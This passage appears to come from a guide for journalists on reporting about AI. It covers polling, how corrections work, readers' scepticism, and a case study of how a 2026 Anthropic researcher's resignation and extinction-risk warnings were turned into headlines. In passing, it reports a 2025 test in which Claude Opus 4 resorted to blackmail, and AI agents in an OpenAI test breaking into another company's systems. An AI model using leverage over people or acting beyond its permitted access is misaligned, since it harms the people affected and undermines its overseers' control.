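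Averages can also hide changes within groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same events, but they may have read different coverage or followed different politicians. President Trump, for example, has dismissed warnings about existential risk. Some people may also have changed whether they call themselves liberal or conservative.

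Public opinion may already have been changing before the event that seems to explain the change. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, and it published these figures before the September resignation. Someone comparing a 2025 poll with one from late September 2026 could credit the resignation with a change that had mostly happened before it.

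In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of participants calling AI's effect on society negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be chance. Even if the rise was real, its cause would be unclear, because the September poll also followed a call from AI company leaders for a slowdown, which 69% of participants had heard about. Comparing those who had heard with those who hadn't wouldn't isolate the call's effect, because people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways.

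A comparison group helps separate the effect of coverage from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose concern among a newspaper's readers rises from 40% to 50% after a series on AI risk, while concern among similar people who don't read the paper rises from 38% to 45%. Subtracting the second group's 7-point rise from the readers' 10-point rise gives an estimated effect of 3 points, instead of the 10 suggested by looking at readers alone. This estimate assumes that concern would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the series.

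Separating the effects of coverage from those of the event itself is even harder, because most people know about an event like the Hugging Face break-in only from coverage. A reporter can ask the narrower question of whether different coverage of the same event would have left people with different beliefs, but answering it requires a survey experiment rather than a poll.

### What a correction can repair

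Corrections usually reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them. In 2021 the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood reported that fact-checks tested in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa reduced belief in false claims by about 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. In earlier experiments on 52 political issues, Wood and Porter found no case where a correction strengthened the false belief, which editors sometimes worry will happen.

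People can remember a correction and still reason from the error. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did this less when the correction also gave another cause, arson. Emily Thorson found in 2016 that false accusations against politicians still lowered people's opinion of them even after people believed a correction.

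In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of this lingering influence and found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original error. Corrections worked less well after a delay, when people had seen the error several times, or when the error had come from a source people found credible. A respected newspaper therefore has the most reason to correct its own errors quickly and is best placed to do so.

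None of these experiments tested corrections to a story about AI, but they suggest how to word one. For the Air Force drone story, a correction could read: "No drone attacked its operator, and no test took place. An officer was describing a thought experiment, which our headline wrongly presented as a real test." This tells readers what is true, what the mistake was and where the story came from. "The Air Force denies that a drone killed its operator" is weaker because it presents the killing as disputed rather than false. A note that says only "This article has been updated" doesn't identify or correct the error.

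Rich and Zaragoza found that implied misinformation is harder to correct than stated misinformation, so a headline that implied something false needs a more explicit correction. If "Chatbot refuses all 300 requests for help with poisons" persuaded readers that the chatbot was safe, adding that the requests were blunt may not be enough. The correction should spell out the conclusion: "The test does not show that the chatbot would refuse a disguised request."

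A correction also has to reach the people who saw the error. Suppose 50,000 people see a misleading headline in their feeds and 6% click. A note at the foot of the article can reach at most the 3,000 who clicked, and most of them have already left. It is better to correct the headline itself, post the correction from the same account, run it in the same place in the newsletter as the original, and write to outlets that copied the story.

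Even then, many people will keep the false belief. If 20,000 of the 50,000 believed the headline, and the correction reaches half of them and convinces 70% of the people it reaches, 13,000 are still wrong. Testing the headline on a few hundred readers beforehand could have prevented much of this.

The same kind of test, run with three groups, can measure how well a correction works. In this invented example, the question is whether a military drone has ever killed its operator in a test.

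| Group | Share who answer yes |
|---|---|
| Never saw the story | 20% |
| Saw the story | 60% |
| Saw the story and the correction | 30% |

The story raised the share of readers who held the false belief by 40 percentage points, and the correction lowered it by 30, so 10 points remain. Detecting a gap between 20% and 30% would take about 290 people per group.

Jacob Freitag, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found in 2023 that corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. A newsroom that judges its work by trust scores alone would therefore have a reason not to publish corrections.

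Old stories sometimes need an update instead of a correction. A 2025 article reporting that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test was accurate, and calling it an error would mislead readers. A dated note at the top, explaining that later Claude models no longer did this in the same test, would leave the original finding in place and help readers avoid applying it to current systems.

### When readers doubt true stories

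Repeated warnings about bad AI coverage could make readers doubt good coverage too. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news. People were good at telling true stories from ones that fact-checkers had found false, with a large average gap of 1.12 standard deviations between the two ratings.

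Participants doubted true news more than they believed false news. Suppose people rate stories from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and give true stories an average of 0.6 and false ones 0.3. Their ratings are then 0.4 too low for true stories and 0.3 too high for false ones. Across the studies, the difference between these two errors averaged 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news.

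People doubted true stories most when the stories went against their politics. They showed no clear tendency to believe or doubt stories that suited their politics. If people respond to AI risk as they do to party politics, someone who thinks the danger is hype may reject a sound report of a break-in, and someone who expects catastrophe may reject a sound report that a model has become safer. The studies don't show this directly, since Pfänder and Altay sorted stories into politics, COVID-19 and everything else.

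These studies also used false stories that fact-checkers had rejected. People may be much worse at noticing when an accurate sentence leaves out a test's conditions, which is the more common fault in AI coverage. Participants asked to judge accuracy may be more suspicious than they are when reading the news in daily life.

General suspicion does the most damage when most stories are true. Suppose 90 of 100 stories about AI are accurate, and readers believe 70% of the accurate ones and 30% of the false ones. They misjudge 30 stories, disbelieving 27 accurate ones and believing 3 false ones. If a campaign against AI hype then makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe any story, they disbelieve nine more accurate stories and believe one fewer false one, which raises the total they misjudge to 38.

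Criticising a particular claim is therefore safer than telling people not to trust AI headlines. A correction can also state which parts of a story were right. After the Moltbook posts, for example, a reporter could have written that people were probably behind many of the viral manifestos but the platform's security holes were real.

A comprehension test should also check whether readers have become too sceptical of true claims. Participants can judge a false statement and a true one that sounds improbable, such as "AI agents running an OpenAI test broke into another company's systems". If a new version of a story makes people reject both, it has made them more suspicious but not better informed.

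## One story from post to headline: the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, before that month's polls, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general skills from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence.

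The most repeated sentence in Coxon's thread was a claim about other people's beliefs, that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*). He gave the end of the decade as the date.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct about this belief. (Alignment means getting AI to do what its developers intend.) Hubinger put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a second post he said that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

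Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, then posted in a personal capacity. He wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

| Speaker | Whose belief | Outcome | Time horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "The people building AI" | AI could kill everyone | End of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | His own | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Over 10% |
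| Marks | "AI developers" | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Could be the next few years | None given |

The time horizons are easy to confuse. In September 2026, "by the end of the decade" meant within a little over three years, if the decade ends with 2029. "Within the next decade" most naturally means within ten years, by September 2036. Hubinger's figure therefore isn't his estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% over ten years works out to about 3.4% by the end of 2029.

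Coxon gave several interviews over the next few days. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* collects some of his answers. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" because current models aren't intelligent enough. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The article describes the second answer as tightening the clock, but losing control of AI and dying from it are different outcomes and could be years apart.

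### What 150 million views measure

Coxon's post had over 115 million views on 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and over 150 million a day later, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). Hubinger's first post had more than 10 million, according to BBC figures in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hubinger's post, which included a probability, got far fewer views than Coxon's, which didn't, but replies like Hubinger's usually get fewer views anyway.

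PBS carried a report that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. But X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. A view also doesn't mean that the person read the post or agreed with it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered, because by September most Americans had turned against new data centres. Forlini also points to the Hugging Face break-in, which had given people a concrete example of AI acting dangerously.

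Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is no reason to believe him either more or less than Leike or Sharma.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, gives the simpler explanation that "fear sells". In the Upworthy trials, fearful words slightly reduced clicks, but Coxon's post spread mostly through sharing.

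### What Coxon was in a position to know

Coxon's thread contains three kinds of claim, and the evidence for each is different.

His claim about what AI developers believe is the best supported. Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, all confirmed it, and Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, wrote that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. Nobody has shown how many researchers believe this. "The people building AI" sounds like all of them, and those who disagreed had less reason to reply. An anonymous survey of staff would be a much better test than a few replies on X.

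The accusation that the companies are acting irresponsibly has less support. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would under pressure. Hubinger, who supposedly backed him, wrote that the company was trying its best. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist quoted by Forlini, objected that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Even so, Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline, a word that leads readers to expect evidence of hidden wrongdoing.

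The forecast that AI could soon kill everyone is the weakest of the three as evidence. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) describes CNN asking Coxon how extinction could happen. Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's agents, which anyone could have read about in the news. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had any other evidence. He also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

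A reporter could have asked Hubinger how likely he thinks it is that someone will build superintelligence within ten years. His answer would have helped show whether he disagrees with other experts about the speed of progress or about the danger.

News outlets and critics both misdescribed Coxon's experience. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* says he left Anthropic "after a three-year stint", when he had been there for four months. The Daily Wire complained that national coverage left out how short his time there was. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, makes the opposite mistake, mocking the four months without mentioning that Coxon had worked at OpenAI for more than two years. A fair description would have been "a researcher who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic".

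### Six headlines and the words behind them

The headlines below are about the same few posts. The first, Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’*, quotes Coxon directly. The fifth, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), is from the British outlet Novara Media, which reported the story on 9 September. Some headlines are shortened here.

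| Source | Headline | Whose belief | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | "The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All" | Kept | Dropped |
| International Business Times | "AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030" | Kept | Kept |
| Forlini | "An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030" | Changed to Coxon's own | Kept |
| NDTV | "AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End" | Dropped | Kept |
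| Williamson | "Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'" | Changed to Coxon's own | Changed from about three years to ten |
| International Business Times | "Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI Could Kill All Humans" | Kept (Hubinger's) | Dropped |

All six headlines kept "could", so none of them turned the warning into a prediction. However, adding "could" to a probability changes its meaning. Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI will kill all humans, but "over 10% odds AI could" literally means the chance that this is possible.

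None of the six headlines makes clear that the danger comes from future systems, though adding the word "future" would have done so. Several of the articles include Hubinger's statement that present models pose little risk, but people who read only the headline may think the chatbot on their phone is the threat.

Coxon evidently shares his colleagues' fears, but changing whose belief it was still matters. His colleagues can confirm or deny what they believe, so that part of the story can be checked now. "AI could kill us all by 2030" is a claim about the world, and four months at Anthropic don't make him an authority on it.

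The Novara headline puts words in quotation marks that Coxon didn't write. The article quotes him correctly, so the mistake probably came from mixing his post with Hubinger's. The misquote also makes his warning less urgent by giving humanity ten years instead of three. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* gives both timeframes, with "by 2030" in the summary and "within the next decade" in a caption.

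Similar changes happened inside articles. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens by saying that three researchers warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", though Hubinger's figure was for ten years. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, but also reports that Anthropic is not on a path to finding a plan for superintelligence, when Hubinger had written "not clearly on track".

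The version PBS carried is too reassuring. In it, Coxon warns that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life", a phrase that also covers dangers to only a few people. "Some" may well be more accurate than Coxon's own wording, but a reporter who thinks so should quote him and then question the claim.

Opinion writers went further. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* presents a warning from three individuals as a threat from the company. It also says the researchers declared no interest in stopping, although Marks had written that many staff at AI companies desperately want to slow down, and Coxon had just quit.

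Marcus (2026) took the sceptical side in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, denying in the full headline that AI will do so by 2030. Coxon had written "could", so someone who thinks the chance is 3% could agree with both of them.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the resignation under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Anyone who treats the monitor's total as a count of harm is therefore counting a resignation as harm.

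### Is the danger an advertisement?

Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, in a listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Many people therefore read Hubinger's post as marketing, while others thought it was a terrible blunder so soon before the sale. Both groups were guessing how the post would affect the share price.

The Mint column makes the marketing charge most fully. It argues that frightening stories advertise AI's power and also make companies look unusually responsible because they reveal their own products' dangers. Bode adds that talk of doomsday can make it easier to pass laws that protect the biggest companies, and can distance executives from their own bad decisions. Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher, thinks that describing models as if they had human abilities leads investors and customers to overestimate the technology.

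These effects are plausible, and a company could benefit from them without planning to. But parts of the argument don't fit this case well. Mint's columnist notes that the people spreading such stories avoid blaming particular companies, which protects the share sales. Coxon blamed two companies by name and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. A ban could preserve the leaders' advantage over smaller rivals, but it would also stop them from selling the better models that investors are paying for.

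Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". She then pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such values. If many investors reacted as she did, the messaging would have failed as marketing.

Coxon's finances are less simple than his supporters suggest, because he gave up Anthropic shares but still holds shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to list. He resigned two months before he would have owned any of the Anthropic shares, and he told Axios he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Forlini counts this in his favour. But he could gain from his OpenAI shares if frightening stories make all AI companies look more valuable, or lose if the stories lead to strict regulation, so an article that mentions the Anthropic shares should also mention the OpenAI ones.

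The warnings also predate the planned listings. CNN (2023) reported the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that industry leaders signed in May 2023. That same month, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. These dates weaken the charge but don't disprove it, since companies need investors long before they sell shares to the public. Hinton's case is stronger evidence of sincerity because he no longer had an employer to promote.

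Goertzel (2026), who develops AI himself, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon feared AI before he joined either company and timed his resignation with help from a network of activists. That would make the episode a campaign against the companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was an advertisement for them. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

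If Goertzel is right about the order of events, that affects how much outsiders can learn about the company from the resignation. They can learn more if an employee became frightened because of what he saw inside than if he was already frightened when he arrived. A reporter could settle much of this by asking Coxon what he believed before he joined OpenAI and what he saw that changed his mind.

None of these motives settles whether AI is dangerous. Cigarettes cause cancer even if a tobacco company's rival has selfish reasons for saying so. A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to look for independent evidence, and here there was little on either side. Ball, one of the harshest critics of the coverage, thinks that both Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, but he objects that they had not given good reasons for what they believed.

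### Too much alarm, or too little?

Critics who thought the coverage too alarming had a good case about the evidence, but some misdescribed the claim. Bode writes that the press told the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone, and he attributes much the same view to Coxon. But Coxon had told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. Marcus is more careful. He rejects the 2030 scenario but defends Coxon against false attacks on his career. He also separates what Coxon could testify to from speculation, a distinction he thinks the media too rarely make.

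Ball also worries that the story displaced coverage of problems such as fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks talk of existential threats can be a smokescreen for present dangers. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this among readers, but a week of front pages about extinction does leave less room for other stories.

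Others thought the press had been too calm for years. Well before this episode, Columbia Journalism Review argued that expert debate over whether AI threatens humanity's existence was enough to make it an existential question, and that journalists might have to get used to covering it as one. Axios acknowledged that the September warnings were vague and impossible to check, but called it reckless not to take them seriously, because the people making them had seen models the public had not. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they talk to the press.

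The coverage was arguably both too alarming and too mild, because it gave the most emphasis to the claim that was hardest to check. None of the six headlines mentions Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Unlike the 10% figure, this is a statement about the present, from someone whose job is to know, and reporters can follow it up. Marks had already given a partial answer, writing that insofar as there is a plan, it is to make AI good enough at alignment to align its successors better than people can align today's models.

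Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, but it had published a risk assessment in August. In it, the company rated two routes to serious harm from its models as low-risk, but admitted that it was less confident than before and saw early signs that progress might be speeding up. A story based on that assessment and Hubinger's admission would have been less frightening than "AI could kill us all" and harder to dismiss.

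### A briefing for Spanish journalists

Spain's Science Media Centre, which helps journalists find scientific experts, held a briefing on Friday 18 September and described it in *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). López de Mántaras and two other senior researchers, Senén Barro and Nuria Oliver, spoke to journalists about whether AI could kill everyone, what evidence supports the warnings and who might profit from them.

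Barro saw no basis at present for claiming that the world is on the brink of an existential risk. But he thought AI had become capable enough to cause serious concern about cybersecurity and weak regulation, and compared its developers to carmakers who add engine power while nobody improves the roads. Oliver considered existing tools dangerous because they can behave in harmful ways that nobody predicted. López de Mántaras wanted to redirect research towards more specialised systems that people can understand and control.

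The briefing gave reporters access to informed people outside the companies who could separate present dangers from future ones, which much of the first week's coverage lacked. But remarks about the risk "at present" and about being "on the brink" don't answer Hubinger, who also thought the present risk was low. Barro complained that low public investment and company secrecy make it hard for academics to keep up with the leading models. That limits how confidently they can contradict insiders. The published account of the briefing quotes nobody who shares Hubinger's view, so a reporter who relied on it alone would have heard only one side of the dispute.

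The question in the subtitle, how much of the story is science and how much is marketing, leaves out Ball's view that the researchers sincerely believe something they can't yet support.

### The story rewritten

Hubinger's estimate makes a better headline than Coxon's claim, because it has a named source, a probability and a time horizon:

**Anthropic researcher sees over 10% risk that future AI kills everyone within ten years**

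A colleague who read only this could say who made the estimate, what it covers, how likely the outcome is and by when. The most probable mistake is to think that Anthropic as a company endorses the figure, so the article has to deal with that early. A newsletter needs something shorter:

**One Anthropic researcher's 10-year odds that AI kills everyone: over 10%**

The number comes after the source and the time horizon so that if a phone cuts off the end of the headline, readers lose the number first. Ending with "and why he still works there" would probably attract more readers, but Hubinger hasn't fully explained in his posts why he stays, so a reporter would have to ask him first.

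Here is an opening of 100 words:

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10%. He considers the risk from today's models low, but fears future systems that improve themselves. The figure is his personal judgment, and he does not explain it in his post. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Coxon says he has not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat rivals. It is unclear how many of Hubinger's colleagues share his estimate.

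The next paragraph should go to someone who disagrees, such as Marcus or Barro, and the one after that to Anthropic's missing plan.

These versions leave out the drama of the resignation, the "us" in "kill us all" and the reckless companies. Readers would probably share the accurate story less because it gives them no one to be angry with.

In Serra-Garcia's experiment, summaries written to inform got a fifth fewer clicks than those written to attract clicks. As a rough comparison, if the same ratio held here and 7,500 of 100,000 people would have opened the story under a clickbait headline, about 6,000 would have opened it under an accurate one. The other 94,000 would still have seen from the accurate headline that the estimate was one researcher's, concerned future AI and covered ten years.
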